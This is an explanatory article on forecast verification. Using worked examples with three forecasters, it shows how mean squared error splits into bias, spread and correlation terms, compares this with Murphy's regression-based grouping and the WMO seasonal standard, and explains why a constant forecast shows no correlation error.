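# How mean squared error splits into bias, spread and correlation, and why it misses poor correlation in a constant forecast

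## What do mean squared error, spread and correlation measure?

Forecast verification compares forecasts with what then happened to find out how good the forecasts were. When each forecast is a single number, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature or the flow of a river, the most common score is the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared differences between the forecasts and their outcomes. A lower MSE is better, and perfect forecasts have an MSE of zero.

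Mean squared error (MSE) combines different kinds of fault into one number. Forecasts can be too high overall, vary too much or too little from case to case, or rise when the outcomes fall. MSE splits exactly into three terms that correspond to these faults. The third term is zero for anyone who gives the same forecast every time, regardless of how much that person knows. Five invented cases are enough to introduce the elementary statistics that explain why.

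### Five outcomes, three forecasters

Suppose five towns get 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 centimetres of rain, and three forecasters have each predicted the amount for every town.

| Case | Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Forecast A is 3 in every case. Forecast B follows the overall trend of the outcomes but swaps the first value with the second and the third with the fourth. Forecast C has the right five values, but their order has little relation to the outcomes.

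Write f for a forecast, x for the outcome in the same case, and n for the number of such pairs (five here). Then

MSE = the sum of (f − x)² over all pairs, divided by n.

A's errors are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. Their squares add up to 10, so A's MSE is 10/5 = 2. B is off by one in four cases and exactly right in the fifth, so its MSE is 4/5 = 0.8. C's errors are 2, 3, −2, 0 and −3. Their squares add up to 26, so C's MSE is 26/5 = 5.2. B has the lowest MSE and therefore ranks first, followed by A and then C.

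Squaring removes the signs of the errors. Without it, all three forecasters would get a perfect score, because each one's errors add up to zero. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, an online guide from an international working group of verification specialists, warns that a bad forecast can get a perfect score on the plain average error if its errors cancel out. C is an example of such a forecast.

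Squaring also gives large errors more than their proportional weight. In the guide's example, ten days of temperature forecasts have errors from 1 to 6 degrees. The squared errors add up to 100, so the MSE is 10, and the worst day alone contributes 36 of the 100. The MSE is in squared degrees, which are hard to interpret, so people often report its square root instead, here about 3.2 degrees. Forecasters rank in the same order on either measure.

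### Spread

The mean of the five outcomes is 3. The outcomes differ from it by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average of the squared differences is 10/5 = 2. This average is called the variance. Its square root, about 1.41, is the standard deviation, which measures a typical distance from the mean in the original units.

Many textbooks and programs divide by n − 1 where this calculation divides by n. They do so when the data are a sample and the aim is to estimate the variance of some larger population. Here the aim is only to describe the pairs at hand, and the divisor is n throughout. (With n − 1 in one place and n in another, the split of MSE would no longer add up exactly.)

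B and C both use the numbers 1 to 5 once each, so their forecasts have the same mean and standard deviation as the outcomes. A's forecasts have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of zero. "Spread" here means this standard deviation across cases, written s_f for the forecasts and s_x for the outcomes. Weather services also use the word for how much several runs of a model differ on a single day, which is a different quantity. The spread of A's forecasts is zero however sure or unsure A is about each town.

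The decomposition here describes how a fixed set of forecasts varies from case to case. The bias–variance trade-off instead concerns a model refitted on different training samples, and its "variance" is how much the prediction for one case changes between refits. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) draws a parallel distinction between estimation and forecast evaluation.

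### Correlation, and why A has none

Correlation measures how closely forecasts and outcomes move together. For each case, take the forecast's distance from the mean forecast and multiply it by the outcome's distance from the mean outcome. The product is positive when both lie on the same side of their means and negative when they lie on opposite sides. The average of the products is the covariance. Dividing by both standard deviations removes the units and gives the Pearson correlation:

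r = covariance / (s_f × s_x).

For B, the forecasts' distances from their mean are −1, −2, 1, 0 and 2. Multiplying each by the matching outcome's distance from the outcomes' mean gives 2, 2, 0, 0 and 4, which average 1.6. The forecasts and the outcomes each have a standard deviation of √2, so the product of the two is 2, and r = 1.6/2 = 0.8. For C, the products are 0, −2, 0, 1 and −2, which average −0.6, so r = −0.6/2 = −0.3.

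Correlation always lies between −1 and 1. At either extreme, a plot of outcomes against forecasts is a straight line, rising for 1 and falling for −1. A correlation of zero means there is no straight-line relation, though there may still be a curved one. If the numbers 1 to 5 are repeatedly shuffled at random, their correlations with the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5, so C's −0.3 could easily have arisen by chance.

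Now try the same for A. Every forecast equals the mean forecast, so every distance is zero, every product is zero, and the covariance is zero. The divisor is 0 × 1.41, which is also zero. That leaves

r = 0/0,

and this has no value. Dividing 0 by 0 means asking which number, multiplied by 0, gives 0, and every number does. Software has to return something, and SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, returns "not a number" along with a warning that the input was constant.

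A's correlation is undefined, not zero. A correlation of zero means that the forecasts varied but had no linear relation to the outcomes, and A's forecasts never varied. Correlation also has no single limit as the variation in the forecasts shrinks to zero, because it can take any value from −1 to 1 however small the variation is. Suppose A had forecast 2.98, 2.99, 3, 3.01 and 3.02. For anyone planning around the rain, these are the same as A's actual forecasts. The MSE is 1.96 instead of 2, but the correlation with the outcomes is exactly 1. If the same five numbers are put in reverse order, the MSE is 2.04 and the correlation is exactly −1.

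### Shifts and rescaling

Changing all the forecasts in the same way can change the MSE a lot without changing the correlation. If B adds 10 to every forecast, giving 12, 11, 14, 13 and 15, the MSE rises from 0.8 to 100.8. The correlation stays at 0.8 because the mean forecast also rises by 10, so each forecast's distance from the mean is unchanged. If B instead doubles every original forecast, giving 4, 2, 8, 6 and 10, the MSE rises to 12.6. The correlation is still 0.8 because the covariance and s_f both double, and the two changes cancel.

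Adding a constant to every forecast, or multiplying every forecast by a positive number, does not change the correlation. Multiplying by a negative number reverses its sign. If forecasts were issued in Fahrenheit and observations recorded in Celsius, the MSE would be very large, but the correlation would be the same as if the units had matched. This is why JWGFVR cautions that a forecast with large errors can still correlate well with the observations.

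MSE measures how far off the forecasts are if you use them as they stand, while correlation measures how well they could work after the best straight-line conversion. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification, listed these as separate qualities of a forecast, calling the first accuracy and the second association.

### Compared with what?

Whether an MSE of 0.8 is good depends on the units and on how much the outcomes vary. Schaefli and Gupta (2007), writing for hydrologists, argue that scores based on squared errors can only be properly interpreted next to a reference value. For example, the ten temperature forecasts have an MSE of 10, which looks worse than C's 5.2. But the observed temperatures ranged from −1 to 24 degrees, and forecasting their mean of 14.2 every day would have given an MSE of about 51.

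That last forecast is the usual point of comparison. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Climatological forecast* defines the term as a forecast based only on a region's climatological statistics, without using current conditions. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, training material on verification, points out that a forecaster can copy a station's average temperature from a table without knowing anything about today's weather. Below, "climatology forecast" means the simplest version, which gives the mean of the outcomes every time, as in A's column.

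The skill score compares a forecaster with this reference:

skill = 1 − (MSE of the forecast / MSE of the climatology forecast).

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1. A forecast only as good as climatology has a skill of 0, and worse forecasts have negative skill, with no lower limit. A is the climatology forecast here, so its ratio is 2/2 and its skill is 0. The skill of the other two can be calculated the same way, and the ten temperature forecasts have a skill of about 0.80.

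| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of forecasts | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of forecasts | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| MSE | 2 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| Correlation with outcomes | undefined | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Skill score | 0 | 0.6 | −1.6 |

When the reference forecast is the mean of the outcomes being tested, the denominator is the variance of those outcomes, which is why A's MSE and the variance are both 2. But nobody knows that mean in advance. If past records had suggested a long-run average of 4, a constant forecast of 4 would have had an MSE of 3 and a skill of −0.5 relative to the sample mean. The sample mean is a demanding reference in that respect, because it has the lowest MSE of any constant forecast.

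In another respect, the observed mean can be far too easy to beat. With this baseline, the meteorologists' skill score is the same as the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency that hydrologists have used for decades, as Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009) point out in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*. Nash and Sutcliffe (1970) proposed it in *River flow forecasting through conceptual models* to judge models that predict river flow from rainfall. They added up the squared differences between the observed flows and their mean, and called this total the "initial variance", or the "no model" value. A model's efficiency was the proportion of that total it accounted for. Gupta and colleagues also describe a common criticism of the score. A river fed by snowmelt runs high and low at predictable times of year, so a model that reproduces only this seasonal cycle easily beats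 a constant average and looks more skilful than it is. For such rivers, several hydrologists recommend a seasonal average as the baseline.

### What A's score leaves open

A has a lower MSE than C, 2 against 5.2, and a better skill score. This ranking is reasonable if the forecasts are used without adjustment. A town that planned for 3 centimetres of rain, as A forecast, would on average have been less far off than one that followed C.

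A good forecaster should also be able to tell one case from another, so that the forecasts differ when the outcomes differ. This ability is called discrimination in Murphy's list. B's forecasts clearly show some of it, C's show no sign of it, and A's give no evidence either way. Someone who knew only that rainfall in these towns averages 3 centimetres could have made A's forecasts. So could someone who knew the correct order of all five towns, from driest to wettest, but wrote 3 each time out of caution. These two people would get the same MSE, and the same result on any other score computed from the forecasts and outcomes. C gave different forecasts for different towns, and part of C's MSE of 5.2 comes from matching them to the towns badly. A's MSE of 2 includes no error of this kind, although A has given no more evidence than C of being able to tell a wet town from a dry one.

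## How does mean squared error split into bias, spread and correlation?

Rearranging the formula for MSE shows how much of it comes from a wrong average, how much from a wrong amount of variation and how much from poor correlation. The rearrangement takes only school algebra and is exact for any set of pairs, whatever their number or distribution.

### Separating the means

Start with a single error, f − x. Let b be the mean forecast minus the mean outcome. Let f′ be the forecast's distance from the mean forecast and x′ the outcome's distance from the mean outcome, the same distances that went into the covariance. Then

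f − x = b + (f′ − x′).

The first part, b, is the same in every case, and the part in brackets changes from case to case. Squaring both sides gives

(f − x)² = b² + 2b(f′ − x′) + (f′ − x′)².

Now average over all n pairs. The left side becomes the MSE, and b² stays as it is. The middle term disappears, because distances from a mean always average zero. That leaves

MSE = b² + the average of (f′ − x′)².

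Suppose we add 1 to each of B's forecasts, giving 3, 2, 5, 4 and 6. The errors are then 2, 0, 2, 0 and 1, and the MSE is 9/5 = 1.8. Here b is 1, and the parts in brackets are 1, −1, 1, −1 and 0, which are B's original errors. Their average square is 0.8, and 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The middle terms are 2, −2, 2, −2 and 0, which add up to zero. In the same way, adding 10 to every forecast raised B's MSE by 100.

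Some weather modellers stop at this two-part split. Slides from NCEP/EMC, the modelling centre of the US weather service, split the error of the service's global model into a part from the difference in means and a part from "pattern variation". The pairs are points on a map, so the means and standard deviations are taken across the map. The slides compare a coarser and a finer version of the model. For the height of pressure surfaces, the coarser version's error came mostly from the means in the lower stratosphere and mostly from the pattern in the troposphere, the layer below. The finer version had less error in the troposphere because the pattern part shrank, but both parts grew in the lower stratosphere. A single MSE for the whole atmosphere would not have shown these differences.

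### Separating spread from correlation

The pattern part still mixes two faults. Multiplying out the square gives

average of (f′ − x′)² = average of f′² + average of x′² − 2 × average of f′x′.

The first two averages are the variances, s_f² and s_x². The third is the covariance, which equals r s_f s_x by the definition of r. (If the forecasts never vary, r has no value, but the covariance is still zero.) So

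MSE = b² + s_f² + s_x² − 2 r s_f s_x.

The two variances would form a perfect square if −2 s_f s_x stood beside them. Subtract 2 s_f s_x, then add it back so that the total does not change:

s_f² + s_x² − 2 r s_f s_x
= (s_f² − 2 s_f s_x + s_x²) + 2 s_f s_x − 2 r s_f s_x
= (s_f − s_x)² + 2 s_f s_x (1 − r).

Putting b² back in front gives the full split:

MSE = b² + (s_f − s_x)² + 2 s_f s_x (1 − r).

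These are the bias term, the spread term and the correlation term. None can be negative, because the first two are squares and r is never above 1. A good result on one term therefore cannot cancel a bad result on another, and the MSE is zero only when all three terms are zero.

B's forecasts have the same mean and spread as the outcomes, so the correlation term is the whole MSE: 2 × √2 × √2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.8. The same is true of C, whose MSE is 4 × 1.3 = 5.2. The worst possible ordering of the same five numbers is 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, which has a correlation of −1 and an MSE of 4 × 2 = 8.

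Gupta and colleagues give the same three terms and explain what they mean for a river model. The bias term shows whether the model gets the total volume of water right, the spread term shows whether its flows vary as much as the real ones, and the correlation term reflects the timing and shape of the rises and falls. They warn that many combinations of the three can produce the same MSE, which makes it hard to choose between models on MSE alone.

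Forecasts for the five towns can have the same MSE for different reasons. B has an MSE of 0.8, all from correlation. A second forecaster who gave every town its true rainfall plus 0.89 centimetres would also have an MSE of 0.8, all from bias. A third who forecast 2.26, 2.63, 3, 3.37 and 3.74 would have the same MSE, all from spread, because the order of the towns and the mean are both right. Subtracting a constant would make the second forecaster perfect, and multiplying each forecast's distance from 3 by the same factor would make the third perfect, but neither correction would make B perfect.

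Gupta and colleagues also divide each term by the MSE to get its share of the total. Economists had been doing this for decades. Around 1960 the Dutch economist Henri Theil proposed the same three shares, which add up to 1. Economists call them the bias, variance and covariance proportions, or collectively the inequality proportions. For B with 1 added, the bias proportion is 1/1.8, or 56%, the variance proportion is zero and the covariance proportion is 44%.

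Proportions make it easy to compare forecasts in different units, such as inflation and unemployment, but they don't show how large the error is. B and C both have a covariance proportion of 100%, although C's MSE is more than six times B's.

### Murphy's grouping

The square could have been completed differently. Go back to the line before that step:

MSE = b² + s_f² + s_x² − 2 r s_f s_x.

This time, look only at s_f² − 2 r s_f s_x. It would be a perfect square with r² s_x² added. Add that, and subtract it again from the remaining s_x²:

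s_f² − 2 r s_f s_x + r² s_x² + s_x² − r² s_x²
= (s_f − r s_x)² + (1 − r²) s_x².

So the MSE can also be written as

MSE = b² + (s_f − r s_x)² + (1 − r²) s_x².

The total and the bias term are the same as before, but the rest is divided differently. The middle term now compares the spread of the forecasts with r s_x, whereas the earlier spread term compared it with s_x.

Linear regression explains why r s_x appears. The straight line that best predicts the outcomes from the forecasts has a slope equal to the covariance divided by s_f², or r s_x / s_f. This slope is 1 exactly when s_f = r s_x, which is also when the middle term is zero. The last term, (1 − r²) s_x², is the MSE that remains after replacing every forecast with the line's value at that forecast.

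B's line has a slope of 0.8 and passes through the point where both means are 3. When B forecasts 5 centimetres, which is 2 above the mean, the line gives an outcome of 4.6, only 1.6 above the mean. B's high forecasts tend to be slightly too high and its low ones slightly too low. The values on the line for the five towns are 2.2, 1.4, 3.8, 3 and 4.6. Their MSE is 0.72, which is (1 − 0.64) × 2. The other 0.08 of B's MSE of 0.8 is the middle term.

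The split can also be shown geometrically, with a forecast arrow of length s_f and an outcome arrow of length s_x drawn from one point at an angle whose cosine is r. By the law of cosines, the squared distance between their tips is s_f² + s_x² − 2 r s_f s_x, which is the MSE without the bias term. A perpendicular from the tip of the outcome arrow to the line along the forecast arrow forms a right-angled triangle with the line between the tips, and Murphy's last two terms are the squares of its shorter sides. Stretching the forecast arrow changes the side that lies along it but not the perpendicular.

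To turn the MSE into a skill score, divide by s_x², the MSE of the climatology forecast, and subtract the result from 1. With the spread ratio α = s_f / s_x, this gives

skill = r² − (r − α)² − (b / s_x)².

Murphy published this form in 1988 and used samples of operational precipitation and minimum-temperature forecasts to see how large its terms typically are. The first term measures the linear association between forecasts and outcomes. Murphy called the second the conditional bias, an error that depends on the forecast value, as with B, whose high forecasts were too high and whose low ones were too low. The third is the unconditional bias, an error in the overall average. Gupta and colleagues note Murphy's point that the conditional bias disappears only when the regression slope is 1. Because the slope describes a straight line, it can equal 1 even when forecasts are wrong on average at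 particular values, if the true relation is curved.

For B the formula gives 0.64 − 0.04 − 0 = 0.6, the same skill as before. Adding 1 to each of B's forecasts gives 0.64 − 0.04 − 0.5 = 0.1. For C the formula gives 0.09 − 1.69 − 0 = −1.6. The formula is still in use. The Python library climpred, which checks climate predictions, has a function for it that cites the 1988 paper.

### Where the two groupings disagree

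The groupings always add up to the same total, but they can describe the same forecasts quite differently. The table adds two versions of B, one that doubles every forecast, as in the earlier example, and one that moves every forecast halfway towards 3, giving 2.5, 2, 3.5, 3 and 4.

| Forecasts | MSE | Bias term | Spread term | Correlation term | (s_f − r s_x)² | (1 − r²) s_x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
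| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| B plus 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| B doubled | 12.6 | 9 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.88 | 0.72 |
| B halfway to 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| C | 5.2 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 3.38 | 1.82 |

In each row, the bias term plus the next two columns gives the MSE, and so does the bias term plus the last two.

All four versions of B order the towns in the same way and have the same correlation, so Murphy's last term is 0.72 for all of them. The correlation term is 0.8 for the original, 1.6 when B doubles the forecasts, and 0.4 when B moves them halfway to the mean. This term is proportional to s_f, so it depends on the spread of the forecasts as well as their correlation with the observations. A forecaster can halve it by halving the spread, without improving the correlation.

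C shows a weakness in Murphy's grouping. The only fault in C's forecasts is their order, so the grouping with a spread term puts the entire 5.2 under correlation, as most people would expect. Murphy's grouping puts 3.38 of it under conditional bias, because the last term uses r², which ignores the sign of r. A correlation of −0.3 counts as much there as one of 0.3, since someone who knew that C's forecasts ran backwards could reverse them and use them. The penalty for not reversing them goes into the conditional bias. If C's correlation had been 0.3, the conditional bias term would have been 0.98, and the last term would still have been 1.82.

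The gap between the last terms of the two groupings has a simple formula:

correlation term − (1 − r²) s_x² = (1 − r)(2α − 1 − r) s_x².

The correlation term equals Murphy's last term when r is 1, or when α is halfway between r and 1. The correlation term is larger if the forecasts vary more than that, and smaller if they vary less, as in the row where B moves halfway to 3. The two terms are close in Gupta and colleagues' simulation of the Pitten River in Austria, where r = 0.86 and α = 0.90. If the variance of the observed flows is taken as 1, the correlation term is 0.252 and Murphy's last term is 0.260, so the choice of grouping hardly matters for a model like this one.

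The two groupings are equally correct, and both can be calculated from b, s_f, s_x and r. The spread term measures whether the forecasts vary as much as the outcomes, while the conditional bias measures whether the forecasts can be taken at face value. A forecaster with imperfect correlation cannot make both terms zero, because the first requires s_f = s_x and the second requires s_f = r s_x.

Murphy also considered forms other than the 1988 one. *General decompositions of MSE-based skill scores* (Murphy, 1996) gives two decompositions for each of several skill scores. Some of these scores compare the forecast with persistence (the forecast that present conditions will continue) or with a mixture of persistence and climatology.

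### Changing the climatology forecast

Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, decomposed the skill score that uses a climatology forecast from earlier records as its reference. This reference adds one more term to the decomposition.

The extra term follows from the separation of means above. A constant forecast that misses the sample mean by d has an MSE of s_x² + d². Dividing by this instead of by s_x² gives

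skill = [r² − (r − α)² − (b / s_x)² + (d / s_x)²] / [1 + (d / s_x)²].

If the long-run average were 4 centimetres, as in the earlier example, d would be 1 and (d / s_x)² would be 0.5. B's skill would then be (0.6 + 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.73, up from 0.6. B's forecasts and the first three terms would be unchanged, and the skill would rise because the climatology forecast would be worse.

### The standard for seasonal forecasts

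The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations agency for weather and climate, has built the decomposition into its rules for seasonal forecasts. These predict conditions such as the average temperature over the next three months. Its 2007 standard, *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, requires forecasting centres to provide the skill score and its three terms at every point of a global grid. It attributes the decomposition to Murphy but prints it multiplied out:

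skill = 2αr − α² − (b / s_x)², before a small correction.

This equals Murphy's form because the two r² terms cancel when (r − α)² is multiplied out. The standard relates the first term to errors of phase, where highs and lows come at the wrong time or place, the second to errors of amplitude, and the third to overall bias. These labels are only approximate, since the "phase" term 2αr also contains the spread ratio. When B moves every forecast halfway to 3, this term falls from 1.6 to 0.8, although the timing of the highs and lows doesn't change.

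Centres must also report r, α and b separately, which avoids this problem. The standard suggests that regional forecasters use these terms to adjust or weight the global forecasts. To support this use, it asks centres to calculate scores from raw forecasts where possible. If a centre had already corrected the mean and variance, b would be close to 0 and α close to 1, and the scores wouldn't show how far off the original model was.

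The correction comes from the way the standard defines climatology. For each year, the climatology forecast is the mean of all the other years, because a real forecaster would not have known the outcome for the year in question. This is a form of cross-validation. Leaving a value out always moves the mean away from it. The wettest of the five towns has 5 centimetres and the other four average 2.5, so the climatology error for that town is 2.5 instead of 2. Every error grows by the same factor, n/(n − 1), and the MSE of climatology grows by the square of that factor, which can be written as 1 + c with

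c = (2n − 1) / (n − 1)².

The skill score then becomes

skill = [2αr − α² − (b / s_x)² + c] / (1 + c).

This is the same adjustment as for a historical mean, with c in place of (d / s_x)². For five towns, c is 0.56, which raises B's skill from 0.6 to 0.74. With 30 years of forecasts, c is only 0.07.

According to the standard, forecasts that have no bias (b = 0) and vary as much as the outcomes do (α = 1) have a skill of 2r − 1 before correction, so they beat climatology only if their correlation is above about 0.5. With the correction, the exact threshold is (1 − c)/2, which is 0.46 for 30 years and 0.43 for 15. A seasonal forecast with a correlation of 0.3 contains some information about the coming season, but if it varies as much as the outcomes do, its MSE is higher than that of forecasting the long-term average every year.

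The requirement remains in the 2023 edition of the organization's manual, as updated in 2024. WMO (2023) specifies a single skill score for temperature and rainfall over each of three broad zones, the tropics and the regions to the north and south. The three-term decomposition is mandatory at individual grid points. If the centre's model simulates the ocean as well as the atmosphere, it is also mandatory for the Niño 3.4 index, the sea-surface temperature of a part of the Pacific used to track El Niño. Centres calculate the scores from at least 15 years of retrospective forecasts, made by running the present model on past seasons. The formulas have moved from the manual to a website.

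The same manual has looser rules for daily weather forecasts. It requires the mean error, the root mean squared error and a correlation for upper-air temperature and pressure patterns, but only recommends reporting the standard deviations of the forecast and observed fields. With only the three required numbers, a reader can subtract the bias term from the MSE but can't tell how much of the remainder comes from spread and how much from correlation.

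## Why does a constant forecast show no correlation error?

The correlation term, 2 s_f s_x (1 − r), is zero whenever one of its factors is zero. Perfect correlation makes 1 − r zero. Giving the same forecast every time makes s_f zero, so the term is zero regardless of how much the forecaster knows about the five towns.

### Setting the spread to zero

When s_f = 0, the spread term (s_f − s_x)² becomes s_x² and the correlation term drops out:

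MSE = b² + s_x².

For A, b is 0 and s_x² is 2, so the MSE is 2, all from the spread term. The constant forecast of 4 has an MSE of 3 because bias adds 1. Neither MSE depends on which town got which amount of rain. The five amounts can be assigned to the five towns in 120 ways, and A's MSE is 2 in all of them, whereas B's would range from 0 to 8.

This argument has a gap. The correlation r has no value when s_f is zero, and zero times an undefined quantity isn't automatically zero. The covariance closes the gap. Since r s_f s_x is the covariance, another way to write the correlation term is

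2 s_f s_x − 2 × covariance,

which involves no division. For a constant forecast both parts are zero, and so is their difference.

Taking a limit also shows that the correlation term is zero for a constant forecast. Because r lies between −1 and 1, the factor 1 − r lies between 0 and 2, and the correlation term lies between 0 and 4 s_f s_x. As the spread of the forecasts shrinks to zero, this upper bound does too, so the correlation term approaches zero even though r itself need not approach a limit. For the earlier forecasts of 2.98 to 3.02 centimetres, s_f s_x is 0.02, so the term is 0 when the forecasts are in the right order and 0.08, its maximum, when they are in reverse order.

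Some names for the correlation term show that it is weighted. *Comparing Simulated and Measured Values Using Mean Squared Deviation and its Components* calls it the "lack of correlation weighted by the standard deviations". Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) shorten this to "weighted correlation" in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, a study of neural networks that predict numbers. A constant forecast has a standard deviation of zero, which makes the weight zero, so the lack of correlation no longer affects the term.

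The correlation error is also zero when the outcomes don't vary. If all five towns had received 3 centimetres, B's MSE would have been 2, all of it from spread. Few people would find that odd, because nobody can show an ability to tell wet towns from dry ones when every town gets the same rain. When the forecast is constant but the outcomes vary, the forecaster has a chance to show that ability and doesn't take it.

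### Forecasts that barely vary

Real forecasters seldom give exactly the same number every time, so it matters whether the correlation error shrinks gradually as forecasts become more nearly constant or is zero only when they are exactly constant. We can check this by multiplying the distance of each of B's and C's forecasts from 3 by a number k. When k is 1, the forecasts are unchanged, and when k is 0, they are all 3, like A's. At k = 0.1, B forecasts 2.9, 2.8, 3.1, 3 and 3.2, and C forecasts 3, 3.2, 2.8, 3.1 and 2.9.

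Multiplying by a positive k doesn't change correlation, so the correlations stay at 0.8 and −0.3. When k is zero, the forecast is constant and its correlation is undefined.

| k | Spread term (B and C) | B's correlation term | B's MSE | C's correlation term | C's MSE | Gap in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 0.08 | 1.70 | 0.52 | 2.14 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.10 | 2.20 |
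| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 5.20 | 5.20 | 4.40 |

The error from C's poor correlation shrinks gradually with the spread. It adds 5.2 to the MSE at full spread, 0.52 at a tenth of the spread and nothing at zero, although C orders the towns no better in one row than in another. Its share of C's MSE falls from 100% to 24% and then to zero. C's MSE is always 4.4k higher than B's, so at k = 0.1 the difference is only 0.44 square centimetres, even though B's correlation is 0.8 and C's is slightly negative.

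The table also shows that C's MSE falls with every cut in spread and is lowest when C forecasts the same value for every town. A small cut would lower B's MSE, but a cut to k = 0.5 raises it.

### How much a change in correlation is worth

The factor of 4.4 comes from a general rule. Take the form of the MSE with the two variances written out:

MSE = b² + s_f² + s_x² − 2 r s_f s_x.

If the means and spreads stay fixed, MSE changes linearly with r, with a slope of −2 s_f s_x. For the five towns, with the forecasts scaled by k, the slope is −4k. B and C differ in correlation by 1.1, so their MSEs differ by 4.4k.

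At full spread, raising the correlation by 0.1 lowers the MSE by 0.4. At a tenth of the spread, it lowers the MSE by 0.04, and for a constant forecast the correlation error is already zero. Dividing these reductions by s_x² gives the gain in skill score, which is 2α per unit of correlation, whatever units the forecasts are in. If the forecasts vary a tenth as much as the outcomes, raising the correlation by 0.1 raises the skill score by only 0.02.

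Other faults don't shrink in the same way, so they can easily outweigh poor correlation when the forecasts have little spread. Suppose one forecaster gives 3.28, 3.29, 3.3, 3.31 and 3.32, which is the right order but 0.3 centimetres too high on average. A second gives 3.02, 3.01, 3, 2.99 and 2.98, which has the right mean but exactly the wrong order. The first has an MSE of 2.05 and the second 2.04, so the perfectly reversed forecasts rank slightly higher. That ranking is correct for planning around amounts of rain, but wrong for judging who can tell a wet town from a dry one.

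The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients* gives a teaching example with a larger contrast. The outcomes alternate between −1 and 1 for ten periods. One forecaster predicts 0 in every period except the last, when the published scores imply a forecast of 0.1. Another predicts exactly three times the true value each time, so the correlation is 1. The second forecaster gets every rise and fall right but has an MSE of 4, compared with 0.98 for the first.

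### The same forecasts in Murphy's grouping

In the grouping without a separate spread term, the MSE was

MSE = b² + (s_f − r s_x)² + (1 − r²) s_x².

Setting s_f to zero turns the last two terms into

r² s_x² + (1 − r²) s_x² = s_x².

r cancels whatever its value, so the total is the same as before. But the division between the two terms depends entirely on r, which is undefined for a constant forecast. If r were 0.8, A's MSE of 2 would consist of 1.28 for conditional bias and 0.72 for variance that the forecasts leave unexplained. If r were 0, the whole 2 would be unexplained variance, with no conditional bias.

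Regression gives a good reason to choose 0 for A's correlation. All of A's forecasts have the same value, so a regression on them can predict only the mean of the outcomes, which leaves the whole variance unexplained. In *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) used regression to split the MSE into mean, slope and residual components, nearly two decades before Murphy's paper. Their slope component is (1 − slope)² s_f², where the slope is that of the line predicting outcomes from forecasts. When s_f = 0, this component is zero for any finite slope, so the residual component equals s_x².

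So the same 2 square centimetres count entirely as spread error in the grouping with a spread term and, with r set to 0, entirely as unexplained variance in Murphy's. A constant forecast shows no correlation error because of how the first grouping divides the total. Murphy's grouping shows that the forecast accounts for none of the differences between towns.

Murphy's grouping also behaves differently just short of zero. The table gives its two terms for the scaled forecasts, with r set to 0 by convention in the top row.

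| k | B's conditional bias term | B's unexplained variance | C's conditional bias term | C's unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 3.38 | 1.82 |

B's unexplained variance is 0.72 for every k above zero, but 2 when k is zero. The conditional bias term rises towards 1.28 as k falls, then drops to 0 when k reaches zero. These jumps cancel, so the total changes smoothly. When forecasts barely vary, this makes the unexplained variance, Murphy's last term, more informative than the correlation term. It still separates B from C when the forecasts differ by hundredths of a centimetre and both correlation terms are close to zero.

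The ten-period example shows a drawback of that sensitivity. The Economics Network reports a correlation of 0.33 for the forecaster who gave 0 nine times and then 0.1. The grouping with a spread term attributes 96% of the MSE to spread and 4% to correlation. Murphy's terms, which economists call the regression and disturbance proportions when they write them as shares, are 9% and 91%. From the first split, an analyst would correctly conclude that the forecasts vary far too little, and from the second, that they account for little of the variation in the outcomes. But the 0.33 depends on a single forecast. If the forecaster had given the 0.1 one period earlier, the correlation would have been −0.33, while the MSE would have risen by only 0.04.

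Economists disagreed about which set of shares to use. According to The Economics Network, Clive Granger and Paul Newbold preferred the regression and disturbance proportions in 1973. They objected to the goal of giving the forecast and the series equal standard deviations, because even the best possible forecast may vary less than the series. A large spread term therefore doesn't always indicate a mistake, and this applies to constant forecasts too.

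Most real forecasts have a spread well above zero, and the two ways of splitting the MSE still label their error differently. Mincer and Zarnowitz examined one set of business forecasts of the yearly change in American industrial production from 1953 to 1963. The forecasts had a standard deviation of 5.0 index points, against 8.6 for the actual changes, and a correlation with them of about 0.75. The published shares of the MSE are 18.5% for the mean, 5.9% for the slope and 75.6% for the residual. If a spread term replaces the slope term, the last two shares become roughly 31% for spread and 51% for correlation, so about a quarter of the total error changes label.

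### What a constant forecaster pays for, and what stays hidden

MSE does penalize constant forecasts. A's MSE includes the full variance of the outcomes, and any other constant would give a higher MSE.

A does avoid the error that random guessing adds. Someone who knows nothing about the towns and assigns them the numbers 1 to 5 at random will have an MSE of 4 on average, twice A's, though neither can tell the towns apart. Of that 4, 2 comes from variation in the outcomes and 2 from variation in the guesses.

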